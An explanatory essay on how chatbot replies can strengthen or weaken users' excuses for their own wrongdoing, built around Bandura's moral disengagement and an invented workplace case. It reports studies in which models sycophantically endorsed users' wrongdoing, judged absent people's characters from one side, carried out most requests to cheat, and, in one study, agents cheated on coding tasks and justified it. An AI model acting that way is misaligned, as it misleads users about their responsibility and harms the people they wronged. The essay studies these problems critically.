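# Can conversational AI strengthen or weaken people's excuses for their own wrongdoing?

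## How people excuse their own wrongdoing

Self-serving moral reasoning is reasoning about one's own conduct that leans towards the conclusion that one did little or no wrong. It is common. People who have let a friend down or padded an expense claim usually still think of themselves as decent, often by finding reasons why the act hardly counts as wrong. Criminologists and psychologists have been cataloguing those reasons since at least the 1950s.

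People have long tried such stories out on friends, relatives or colleagues, some of whom know the other person involved. Many now also tell them to a chatbot, which usually has no information about the quarrel beyond what the user types. A chatbot *amplifies* self-serving moral reasoning when it makes the user's view of their own responsibility less accurate, and *counteracts* it when it makes that view more accurate. A more accurate view may mean more blame or less, since some people blame themselves for things they could not have helped. Both definitions compare the user's view with the one they would have had without the conversation, so a chatbot that leaves a bad excuse as strong as it was has done neither.

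Worries that AI will amplify excuses mostly concern *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case warrants. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. How often chatbots are sycophantic has to be measured, but what sycophancy could do to an excuse depends on how excuses work.

### Bandura's model of moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people switch off self-blame for an act that breaks their own standards. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) first describes how self-restraint normally works. As people grow up, they adopt standards of right and wrong. They then monitor what they do, judge it against those standards and the circumstances, and respond with self-respect or self-condemnation. Most of the restraint happens in advance,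 because people expect the self-condemnation and hold back from the act to avoid it.

A person can sincerely hold a moral standard and still fail to apply it in a particular situation. Bandura uses this to explain why people with the same standards behave so differently from one situation to the next, without supposing that their character or values have changed. He describes eight mechanisms that can prevent self-blame, which act at four points: how the person sees the act, their own part in it, its consequences, or the victim.

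Three of them change how the act looks. *Moral justification* presents a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, as when soldiers come to see killing as defending their country. *Euphemistic labelling* gives the act a milder name, as when lies became "a different version of the facts" in the Watergate hearings. Bandura also includes here sentences that leave out the person who acted, and quotes a driver who told police that a telephone pole had been approaching the car. *Advantageous comparison* sets the act beside something worse. Bandura considers these three together the most powerful of the set, because they can replace self-blame with pride when someone comes to see a harm as a duty.

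Two more mechanisms obscure a person's own part in the harm. In *displacement of responsibility*, people attribute their act to an authority who ordered or allowed it. Bandura's main evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter commanded people to hurt someone and told them that he took full responsibility for the result. People obeyed more when the authority was more legitimate and closer to them. In *diffusion of responsibility*, people act as part of a group, and each member's share seems minor. Dividing a job into small tasks that seem harmless has this effect, and so does deciding by committee.

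The third point has a single mechanism, *disregard or distortion of consequences*. People avoid looking at the harm or play it down, and if that fails they dispute the evidence for it. Milgram's participants obeyed less as the victim's pain became easier to see and hear, which suggests that people find it easier to harm someone when they are less aware of the suffering.

The last two mechanisms concern the person harmed. In *dehumanization*, the wrongdoer denies that person's human qualities, so their suffering seems to matter less. In *attribution of blame*, the wrongdoer treats the victim or the circumstances as the real cause of the harm. Most quarrels are a series of actions and reactions, and Bandura points out that a person can pick one defensive act by the other side and claim that it started the quarrel.

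This kind of disengagement tends to build up slowly. Bandura describes a prison guard who helped at 126 executions, strapping down the condemned men's legs. At first the guard thought about the work after getting home, but eventually it became just another job.

Bandura's model covers everyday wrongdoing as well as atrocities, although his illustrations come mostly from massacres, terrorism and state killing. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) cites the book *Everybody Does It* to show how common disengagement is in all walks of life, and the questionnaires that researchers give to adolescents include items on matters such as whether teasing really hurts anyone.

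### Robin's message

In an invented case on that smaller scale, Robin and Sam work in a team of four that produces a quarterly report. Robin was supposed to check the figures but didn't, and the report went out with a wrong total. When their manager asked what had happened, Robin knew the missed check was the reason but said Sam had sent the figures late. The manager told Sam off. That evening Robin describes the day to a chatbot and asks whether any of it was wrong. Each of the message's eight sentences shows one of Bandura's mechanisms.

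| What Robin types | Mechanism | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| "I told our manager about Sam's timing because the team deserves to know where the process breaks down." | Moral justification | The act |
| "The check got missed, and I flagged a scheduling issue." | Euphemistic labelling | The act |
| "Last year someone here hid a lost contract for a month, and that was a real lie." | Advantageous comparison | The act |
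| "Our manager had told me to get the report out by noon whatever happened." | Displacement of responsibility | Robin's own part |
| "Four of us had our names on it, and none of the others checked it either." | Diffusion of responsibility | Robin's own part |
| "We sent round a corrected version the next morning, so it did no damage." | Disregard or distortion of consequences | The consequences |
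| "Sam is basically a spreadsheet with legs and won't feel a telling-off." | Dehumanization | The victim |
| "And if Sam didn't leave everything to the last minute, none of this would have happened." | Attribution of blame | The victim |

A real message would combine two or three mechanisms in one sentence and leave out others, but the simplified version makes a few things easier to see.

Most of these sentences could be true. Perhaps the manager did insist on noon, and perhaps somebody did hide a contract. The name of a mechanism describes how a sentence protects Robin's self-image, and an accurate sentence can do that too. Some excuses really do lessen the blame, but whether one of Robin's does depends on the facts, not on which mechanism it fits.

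Robin also did two things that day, missing a check and telling the manager that the fault was Sam's, and the message doesn't keep them separate. Missing the check was a lapse, but blaming Sam is what got Sam into trouble. The noon deadline, the four names and the corrected version all relate only to the missed check. The corrected version fixed the report but didn't help Sam, and by the end a reader may have half forgotten that there was also a false impression to correct.

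Some of the sentences are arguments, and others are closer to word choices. *Moral Disengagement*, a page of teaching notes on moral psychology, applies the same distinction to the mechanisms, saying that reasoning is probably central to moral justification, displacement of responsibility and attribution of blame, whereas a euphemism might work without any reasoning, just by shifting what a person notices. A listener can dispute Robin's claim about what the team deserves to know, but the phrase "flagged a scheduling issue" offers much less to dispute and is easy to repeat without noticing.

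### Related ideas

*Self-serving bias* is the tendency to credit oneself for good outcomes and blame others or circumstances for bad ones. It overlaps with moral disengagement, and people often use the two terms interchangeably, but each can occur without the other. A tennis player who attributes wins to skill and losses to the wind shows self-serving bias, but no moral standard is involved. If the report had won praise and Robin had attributed that to Robin's own careful work, that would also have been self-serving bias without moral disengagement. Moral disengagement, in turn, does not require people to deny that they caused the outcome. Someone who says "Yes, I did it, and I was right to" is using moral justification, a form of moral disengagement, while accepting responsibility for the act.

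Criminologists described much of this before Bandura did. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed five *techniques of neutralization* to explain how young offenders could break rules they mostly believed in. An offender may deny responsibility ("I couldn't help it"), deny the injury ("nobody got hurt"), deny the victim ("they had it coming"), condemn the condemners by claiming that the people judging are no better, or appeal to higher loyalties, such as loyalty to friends. Four of the five have fairly obvious counterparts in Bandura's list, but condemning the condemners has no exact counterpart. Robin would have used this technique by adding that the manager misses deadlines all the time.

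*A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) sorts 1,251 different justifications and excuses from the academic and professional literature into sixty kinds, compared with Bandura's eight. These sixty fall into two groups, denying that the behaviour was deviant and denying responsibility for it. Each group splits in two, which gives four categories. A person can begin by distorting the facts ("that isn't what happened"). If that fails, they can negate the norm ("that rule doesn't really apply here"), then blame the circumstances ("I had no choice"), and finally hide behind themselves ("I've always been hopeless with deadlines"). Each category concedes a little more than the one before, though Kaptein and van Helvoort do not assume that everyone starts with the first or goes in order. The last category has no clear place among Bandura's eight, though it must be one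 of the most common kinds of excuse.

Researchers also differ over when people make their excuses. Sykes and Matza used "neutralization" for a justification that comes before the act and makes it possible, and "rationalization" for one that comes afterwards and makes it bearable. Kaptein and van Helvoort drop the distinction because the literature now uses the two words interchangeably. It would be useful here, though, since people who tell a chatbot about something they did are mostly talking afterwards. But an excuse for a past act can also make a later one possible. On the evening of the message, Robin has already blamed Sam but has not yet decided whether to tell the manager the truth in the morning, so a rationalization for blaming Sam can also serve as a neutralization for staying silent.

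*Self-Serving Justifications* (Shalvi et al., 2015), a well-known review, is also organized around the before-and-after distinction. It calls for some care because Francesca Gino, then at Harvard Business School, co-wrote it, and it draws on papers by Gino and by Dan Ariely of Duke University. Journals have since retracted work by both over problems with the data. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, published an analysis of a 2012 field study on dishonesty that the two had written with three other researchers. The analysis found that the data appeared to be fabricated, according to Poets&Quants' *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely of Tampering With Data* (2026). The journal retracted the paper the next month. In July 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted two of Gino's papers at Harvard's request, Fortune (2023) reported. According to The Harvard Crimson,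 an 18-month investigation at Harvard concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct, a finding Gino disputes, and the university has since revoked Gino's tenure. Ariely had a second paper retracted, a study on procrastination, after outside investigators found signs of tampering, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

None of this undermines the distinction, since Sykes and Matza drew it decades earlier. But the review's passages on how people confess to a wrong or distance themselves from it afterwards rest largely on papers co-written by Gino or Ariely. These more specific claims deserve little weight until other researchers have confirmed them.

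### Two sides of a quarrel

Even if Robin were trying to be scrupulous, the message would still have another problem. People who have hurt someone tell a different kind of story about it than people who have been hurt.

The psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman asked people for true stories about times when somebody had angered them and times when they had angered somebody else (*Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, 1990). Perpetrators tended to describe what they had done as meaningful and comprehensible, while victims tended to describe the provocation as arbitrary or senseless. Perpetrators also mostly told of a single closed incident with no lasting effects, whereas victims set the incident in a long history and described harm and grievance that were still going on.

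Based on this, the researchers suggested that some quarrels start when a victim holds back anger over a series of provocations and finally responds to all of them at once. Although both people describe their own experience honestly enough, the perpetrator has noticed only the latest provocation and so sees a wild overreaction.

The two sets of stories were about different incidents, so we can't tell from the study who misremembered what. People may simply pick different sorts of incident when asked for a story about being hurt and a story about hurting someone. But the cause makes little practical difference to anyone who has to respond to such a story. Either way, the listener hears a *one-sided account*, a story of a conflict told by only one of the people in it, and the selection of events is already biased.

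Robin describes one bad afternoon that was over by the next morning. Sam's account might begin months earlier, with other checks that Robin skipped and Sam quietly did instead. It might continue into the following weeks, with a manager who now goes over all of Sam's work. If Sam then snaps at Robin in a meeting, Robin will tell the chatbot that it was unprovoked. A listener needs the history and the lasting harm to judge fairly, but perpetrators tend to leave both out. Even a listener with flawless moral judgement would probably go too easy on Robin, having only Robin's facts. If Sam were writing to the chatbot instead, Robin would look worse than Robin deserves.

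### How well the evidence supports the theory

People who excuse wrongdoing more also do more of it, and this is among the best-established findings in this area. *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones), combined 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found a correlation of .28 between moral disengagement and aggressive behaviour. This correlation is modest, since it means that disengagement is associated with about 8 percent of the variation in aggression. It was also larger in studies that measured both things by the same method, which suggests that using a single method inflates it somewhat. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023), which drew on 157 studies with 118,501 participants, also found a link between disengagement and transgression.

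Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern among adults at work in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*. People more prone to moral disengagement commit more workplace misconduct and expect to feel less guilty about it, much as Bandura would predict. After the misconduct, however, they reported more guilt and shame than others did, perhaps because they had more to feel guilty about. Either way, excuses evidently don't end self-blame permanently, and a person who explains their wrongdoing to a chatbot may well still blame themselves to some extent.

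These correlations don't show that excusing causes wrongdoing. People might do wrong first and find excuses later, or something else might cause both. Bandura expected excuses and wrongdoing to reinforce each other, with each act prompting an excuse that makes the next act easier. *Mechanisms of moral disengagement as predictors of direct and indirect bullying perpetration* describes the same possible loop for school bullying. Some studies that followed young people over time found that disengagement came before bullying, while others found that aggression came before disengagement.

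Romera, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity*, offer a reason for the confusion. They surveyed 3,017 Spanish adolescents four times at six-month intervals. Those who morally disengaged (excused wrongdoing) more than their classmates went on to bully more than their classmates, but bullying did not predict later disengagement. The researchers also compared each adolescent with that adolescent's own usual level, which comes closer to testing whether one causes the other. In this comparison, neither disengaging more than usual nor bullying more than usual predicted higher than usual levels of the other later. A growing need for popularity came before increases in both disengagement and bullying.

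On this evidence, teenagers who make a lot of excuses are often the ones who bully, but it is much less clear that the excuses cause the bullying. The study doesn't settle the question. Some of the results changed when Romera and colleagues grouped the adolescents by school instead of by classroom, although 13 schools are too few to give reliable results. And if an excuse affects behavior within an hour or a week, surveys six months apart would miss it.

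Experiments give better evidence about causes, but most of the classic ones changed the situation rather than people's reasoning. In a 1975 study by Bandura and two colleagues, supervisors could punish a group of people for poor work with what they believed were electric shocks. The supervisors gave stronger shocks when responsibility was collective and when they had heard the workers described in dehumanizing terms, and they gave the strongest shocks when both were true. In that condition they also often justified the punishment, while supervisors who were personally responsible for people described in human terms rarely did. Because the excuses and the cruelty rose together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the cruelty the excuses caused.

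Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, varied whether people wrote excuses for wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 373 people read about a business dinner where four diners split a €40 bill. Some imagined claiming back their own €10 and others the full €40. Participants then had to argue in writing, as convincingly as they could, either that claiming the full amount was fine or that it was not, regardless of their own view. They then read about a similar dinner on another trip and rated how inclined they would be to claim the whole bill. A second experiment repeated the design with a cashier who hands back too much change. In the third, 109 business students had a chance to deceive a partner over real money, wrote their arguments, and then had a chance to deceive someone new.

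Mulder and van Dijk measured *moral identity*, meaning how central being moral is to a person's sense of who they are, and found that writing excuses mainly affected people who scored low on it. In the first experiment, low scorers who had imagined cheating were about one and a half points more inclined to cheat again, on a seven-point scale, if they wrote excuses than if they wrote objections. Among high scorers, the gap was half that size and could be due to chance. The same pattern was clearer in the second experiment and weaker in the third. Most of the students who deceived a partner in the third experiment told the same lie the second time, whether they had written excuses or objections.

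This is the closest study in the literature to Robin's evening, because it had people write excuses for something they had already done and then face a similar choice. However, everyone wrote either excuses or objections, and there was no comparison group that wrote nothing or wrote about something neutral. The difference between the groups could therefore have arisen because writing excuses weakens people's restraint, or because writing objections strengthens it. Participants also wrote alone and received no reply.

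## How a chatbot's reply can strengthen each kind of excuse

Unlike the people in Mulder and van Dijk's experiments, Robin will get an answer. The chatbot might agree that the noon deadline was impossible, or it might ask how Sam is. Its reply could leave Robin with quite a different view of the events the next morning.

Strengthening an excuse means making it more convincing to the person who offered it, or easier to hold on to. This is harmful only when the excuse is poor.

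### Four routes

Chatbots can strengthen an excuse in at least four ways. The most visible is *endorsing the user's excuse*. Robin blames the deadline, and the chatbot agrees that nobody could have checked the figures in that time. Robin already half believed this and now has a second opinion supporting it, though that opinion is based entirely on what Robin typed.

A chatbot can also *supply a new excuse*. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was shown a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o replied that the poster was not at fault, praised the "intention to clean up" and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins. The poster had mentioned the missing bins, but GPT-4o blamed the park for them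 and added the good intention. A human reply on the forum pointed out that parks deliberately don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

*Adopting the user's softened wording* is harder to notice. If the chatbot refers to "the scheduling issue you flagged", it and Robin are now both using the euphemism, even though the chatbot has not claimed that Robin was right. Cheng and colleagues measured a broader behavior, answering without questioning the assumptions in the question, which they call accepting the user's framing. On open-ended requests for personal advice, eight models did this in 90 percent of replies on average, compared with 60 percent for people. Most of those requests were not about wrongdoing. The rate for people was also high, and nobody can answer a question without accepting much of how it was put.

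The last route is *leaving out the harm or the other person*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on quarrels in which only some participants got sycophantic replies. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. They also note that a seemingly neutral reply can act as approval. If Robin asks how to word tomorrow's message to the manager and the chatbot only offers tips, Robin may reasonably conclude that nothing in the story needed questioning.

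### Two replies to each of Robin's sentences

Matching replies to Bandura's mechanisms is an interpretation. Few studies have coded AI replies by mechanism, and the closest ones examine excuses that AI systems make for their own conduct or for a character's. *PRISON* (2025) codes moral disengagement in what models write when they play criminal suspects. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) examines AI agents that cheated on coding tasks. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent justified it as normal practice after another agent sent a message encouraging it, compared with 3.4 percent when the other agent stayed silent. Language models can evidently produce such excuses, but neither study measures how often they offer them to users.

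The table pairs each of Robin's sentences, slightly shortened, with two invented replies. The reply in the middle column strengthens the excuse, while the one on the right begins in much the same way but does not strengthen it.

| Robin's sentence | A reply that strengthens it | A similar reply that does not |
|---|---|---|
| "The team deserves to know where the process breaks down." (moral justification) | "Being open about problems takes courage, and your team will be better for it." | "It's fair that the team should know about problems. Does your manager know about the missed check too?" |
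| "The check got missed, and I flagged a scheduling issue." (euphemistic labelling) | "After you flagged the scheduling issue, what did your manager do?" | "After you told your manager about Sam's timing, what did your manager do?" |
| "Last year someone here hid a lost contract for a month." (advantageous comparison) | "Next to that, this is a minor mix-up." | "That does sound worse. What would you think of today if it had never happened?" |
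| "Our manager had told me to get the report out by noon." (displacement of responsibility) | "With an order like that, your hands were tied." | "That makes a missed check easier to understand. Did the deadline also affect what you said about Sam?" |
| "Four of us had our names on it." (diffusion of responsibility) | "This was a team failure, so you shouldn't have to carry it." | "Any of the four could have caught it. Whose job was the check?" |
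| "We sent round a corrected version, so it did no damage." (disregard or distortion of consequences) | "Good, so you fixed it quickly and no harm was done." | "Good, so the report is right now. How are things for Sam?" |
| "Sam is basically a spreadsheet with legs." (dehumanization) | "Ha, every office has one! People like that usually shrug these things off." | "Ha! Some people don't show much at work. How do you think Sam took it?" |
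| "If Sam didn't leave everything to the last minute, none of this would have happened." (attribution of blame) | "Sam sounds unreliable, and sooner or later that was going to catch up with Sam." | "Waiting for late figures is frustrating. Would the check have caught the mistake anyway?" |

When Robin offers a moral justification, the chatbot can accept the principle behind it without strengthening the excuse. If the team deserves to know where the process breaks down, as Robin says, it also deserves to know about the missed check, and the chatbot can point this out without adding a standard of its own.

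Both replies to the "scheduling issue" are questions without praise or agreement, so a check for flattery would pass both. But one repeats Robin's euphemism, while the other restores who told whom about what. A chatbot could also overcorrect by writing "after you lied about Sam", which would accuse Robin of lying when the message doesn't show whether Sam's figures were late.

The noon deadline bears only on the missed check. "Your hands were tied" stretches it over what Robin told the manager as well.

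Robin also never says whose job the check was, so a chatbot has no basis for calling the mistake a team failure, and in this case it would be wrong. The harm to Sam is almost as hard to see. Robin describes Sam as someone who leaves things late and "won't feel a telling-off", from which an attentive reader could work out that Sam was told off. A chatbot that responds only to the sentence about the corrected report will miss this.

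The spreadsheet line is a joke, and joking back is friendly. But adding "people like that usually shrug these things off" gives Robin a new claim about Sam's feelings that the chatbot has no basis for. A lecture on Sam's humanity would be accurate but probably wouldn't help. The chatbot can instead let the joke stand and ask how Sam took it, which treats Sam as someone with feelings.

The replies on the right are not recommendations. A reply can leave an excuse no stronger or weaker than it was, and eight such questions in a row would feel like a cross-examination.

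### Validating a feeling and endorsing an act

*Validation of feelings* means acknowledging that an emotion is understandable without judging the act. *Endorsement* means telling the user, outright or by implication, that what they did was right or acceptable. "It makes sense that you panicked when your manager asked" is validation, and it takes none of the four routes. The chatbot doesn't accept an excuse, add one, or repeat a euphemism, and it can still discuss Sam, because Robin can have panicked and still have been wrong to blame Sam.

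A chatbot can easily slip from validating Robin's feelings to validating what Robin did. "It makes sense that you panicked" is about a feeling, but "it makes sense that you said what you said" is about the act, and most people would hear at least some approval in it. Similarly, "anyone would have been scared" can turn into "anyone would have done the same", an excuse Robin hadn't thought of.

Some feelings make the line harder to draw because they already contain a judgement. Being angry with Sam implies that Sam did wrong, whereas being scared of a manager doesn't imply that anybody did. "Your anger is valid" could mean that the anger is understandable or that Sam deserves it, and Robin can take it either way. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, gave four models 690 simulated accounts of low-stakes quarrels that asked for a moral judgement,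 and the replies they quote include "It sounds like your feelings are completely valid". With guilt, the danger is in dismissing the feeling rather than validating it. "You shouldn't feel guilty" sounds comforting, but it also implies that the person did nothing wrong.

A reply that only validates is a borderline case. Each sentence may be fine, but if the chatbot spends four paragraphs on how stressful Robin's day was and never gets to Sam, it has left out the other person.

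Common measures of sycophancy don't separate moral endorsement from emotional validation well. ELEPHANT, the set of tests that Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Social Sycophancy*, counts the two separately but treats both as social sycophancy. Emotional validation appeared in 76 percent of the models' replies to open-ended questions and 22 percent of people's. A reply can be sympathetic and still tell the user that they were wrong, so that gap doesn't measure how much chatbots excuse their users.

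In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite human comments that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong. The model's task was to make the comments more *receptive*, meaning that they showed more willingness to engage with the poster's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases, but the rewritten comments scored clearly more sycophantic on a set of standard measures, three of them from ELEPHANT. By those measures, a comment telling Robin "I can see why you panicked, but you were wrong to blame Sam" could score as more sycophantic than one that just said "you were wrong".

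Isley and colleagues also found some support for the worry about warmth. They gave models the same conflict twice, once as the poster told it and once as a neutral third-person account, and had another model compare how much fault each reply assigned to the poster. A score of 0.5 means the replies lean neither way, and a higher score means the model was more lenient when the poster told the story. When the researchers instructed models to be more receptive, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. At 0.56, more lenient replies to the poster's own account outnumbered harsher ones by 12 in every 100 cases. The shift is modest, but the researchers had asked only for a change of manner.

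The shift almost disappeared when the models wrote their answer first and then reworded it, with instructions to keep the original judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored 0.48 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.50, and both were still much more receptive than before. This suggests that models can keep sympathy and judgement apart but don't reliably do so when they work on both at once. Training may cause a similar shift. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth gave more wrong answers, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a mistaken belief. Those questions had correct answers, though, and it is harder to grade a judgement about whether Robin treated Sam fairly.

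### Verdicts on other people

When Robin blames Sam for leaving everything to the last minute, the chatbot can agree that Sam left things late, or it can go further and call Sam unreliable. The lateness may have happened only once, but unreliability is a trait, which Robin can apply to every other quarrel with Sam. Once Robin sees Sam as unreliable, Robin hardly needs a reason for having blamed Sam this time.

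Verdicts of this kind turn up in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the chatbot service Claude.ai. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the AI company that runs it. No researcher read the chats. A small model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make moral judgements that did not fit their own values, or act against those values. A model then summarized groups of similar conversations without identifying anyone. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human rater's.

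Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in roughly one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent), and the other two kinds were rarer. Rates were higher for personal topics such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 percent of conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues then looked more closely at conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's moral judgements. The risk most often arose when Claude judged somebody's character. In the summaries, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "manipulative". Its judgements were most often about people in users' lives, and also frequently about whether the user had behaved rightly. Nearly all of these users had asked for a judgement, and few disputed the one they got.

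These findings describe a risk. The researchers found no conversation in which a user's moral judgement had demonstrably been distorted, though they could have detected this only if the user had said so in the same chat. Some of the partners may really have been manipulative, and many users may have been victims who were right to leave. The study excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, and it did not count how many of the remaining users had wronged someone. It does show that a widely used chatbot sometimes confidently judges people from only one side's description.

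Such a verdict gives somebody in Robin's position a ready-made way to blame the victim, which can also feel like taking a moral stand. Robin began the evening as someone who might have done something wrong, but could end it feeling like the one who puts up with a difficult colleague.

Anger at others can relieve guilt. In *A cleansing fire*, Rothschild and Keefer (2017) had 267 American adults read a made-up article that blamed climate change on either American or Chinese consumers. Participants rated their guilt over their own effect on the environment and their outrage at oil companies, some starting with guilt and others with outrage. Among those who had read that Americans were to blame, guilt averaged 4.57 on a seven-point scale for people who rated it first and 3.94 for people who rated their outrage first. There was no such difference among those who had read that the Chinese were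 to blame.

To test whether the guilt had simply faded in the minute or two that the outrage questions took, a further experiment gave a comparison group an unrelated questionnaire of the same length. Expressing outrage still restored people's sense of their own morality. In another experiment, Rothschild and Keefer found that people were less prone to this guilt-driven outrage when their sense of being moral had been boosted in an unrelated area. In *Rothschild* (Bowdoin College, 2017), Rothschild insists that the anger is real and adds that people are very bad at knowing why they do what they do.

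Participants had only a small, shared part in climate change, whereas Robin wronged Sam personally. The manager is a closer match for the oil companies, which participants were angry at and which do pollute. Suppose the chatbot tells Robin, "Your manager had no business humiliating Sam like that." This sounds considerate towards Sam, and it may be true. But if the experiments carry over, getting angry at the manager on Sam's behalf could ease Robin's guilt without Robin admitting to having caused the telling-off.

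### Shifting responsibility onto the AI

People can also use the chatbot itself as an excuse. Saying "I asked an AI and it said I'd done nothing wrong" is displacement of responsibility, with the person blaming the AI as an employee might blame a manager.

The best evidence that AI can serve this purpose comes from people who had it act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

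| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95 percent |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75 percent |
| Chose example data | about 50 percent |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15 percent |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each of the 597 participants a way of reporting. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were much the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out a lie such as "if it's a two, report a six", and the researchers connect this to moral disengagement. A vague dial is useful to people who want to avoid knowing exactly what they have asked for. The researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, which may be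 a little harsh on people who moved the dial by one notch.

Whether a machine offers better cover than a person is less clear. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, but there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for it more than humans. A similar experiment on tax reporting found only a small difference. People intended to declare 82.9 percent of their income through a machine and 85.0 percent through a person.

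The helpers differed much more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human helpers carried out 42 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, whereas GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a person who asks a colleague to help with a lie risks being refused, and that risk is also a check on excuses.

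Robin has so far asked only for an opinion. Delegation would begin if Robin asked the chatbot to write the manager a message that "keeps things professional and puts me in a good light". Like setting a goal on a dial, this request gives the chatbot an aim without asking it to lie. The draft might leave out the missed check, and if the truth came out, Robin could blame the chatbot's wording. Sharma and colleagues describe around fifty conversations in which users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached and, in many cases, regretted it. Their summary includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". The second phrase comes close to handing Claude the responsibility, though some of these users also blamed themselves.

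*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether other people accept the excuse, in an experiment with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that recommended either the selfish or the generous choice. A separate group of 633 Americans then learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

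They spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. This fell by about a fifth, to 4.34, if the advice had recommended selfishness, and rose to 6.12 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference. After selfish advice, for example, the averages were 4.33 for AI and 4.35 for humans. The 633 participants assigned slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, but the gap was about two points on a hundred-point scale and came from an exploratory analysis.

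So "the AI told me to" does make people somewhat more lenient, about as much as "a person told me to" does. The effect might well be smaller in ordinary life, because the decision-makers hadn't chosen their advice, whereas Robin can tell the story in a flattering way, ask again if the answer is unwelcome, and mention only the reply that helps. People are also punished more for ignoring good advice, which gives them a reason to do this.

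The experiment also measured how strangers punish, which is different from how guilty the decision-makers felt. Leib and colleagues address the decision-makers' feelings by citing an earlier study of theirs, in which people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one. If this is true of Robin, reassurance from a chatbot could ease Robin's guilt about as much as reassurance from a colleague, even though the colleague might have known Sam.

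## How often, and when, AI systems side with users who did wrong

Robin's chatbot is fictional, so its replies only show what could go wrong. Finding out how often real models side with users who did wrong is harder, because someone must first establish that the users did wrong, which is rarely possible from a chat log.

Researchers have several ways to measure how often AI systems side with users. They can compare a model's verdict with those of people who read the same story. They can change who tells the story, or how, and see whether the model's verdict changes. A company that runs a chatbot can also have a model grade its real conversations for sycophancy. The results range from 9 percent to more than 50 percent, largely because the studies count different things.

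### Comparing models with people

*Science* published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in March 2026. Most of the paper is about how sycophancy affects users, but its first study examined only models. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 11,587 texts and measured how often the replies endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

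Some of the texts were ordinary requests for personal advice, which the researchers paired with answers from advice columnists or top-rated answers on Reddit. Others were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum where the person with the rubbish bags had asked for a verdict. From this forum, the researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster. The rest were single sentences mentioning a potentially harmful act. In one, somebody considers lying about having sent some documents earlier, and in another, somebody recalls thinking they could copy a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

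| Texts | Human replies that endorsed the act | Model replies that endorsed the act (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39 percent | 87 percent |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment blamed the poster | 0 percent, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51 percent |
| 6,560 sentences mentioning a potentially harmful act | no comparison | 47 percent |

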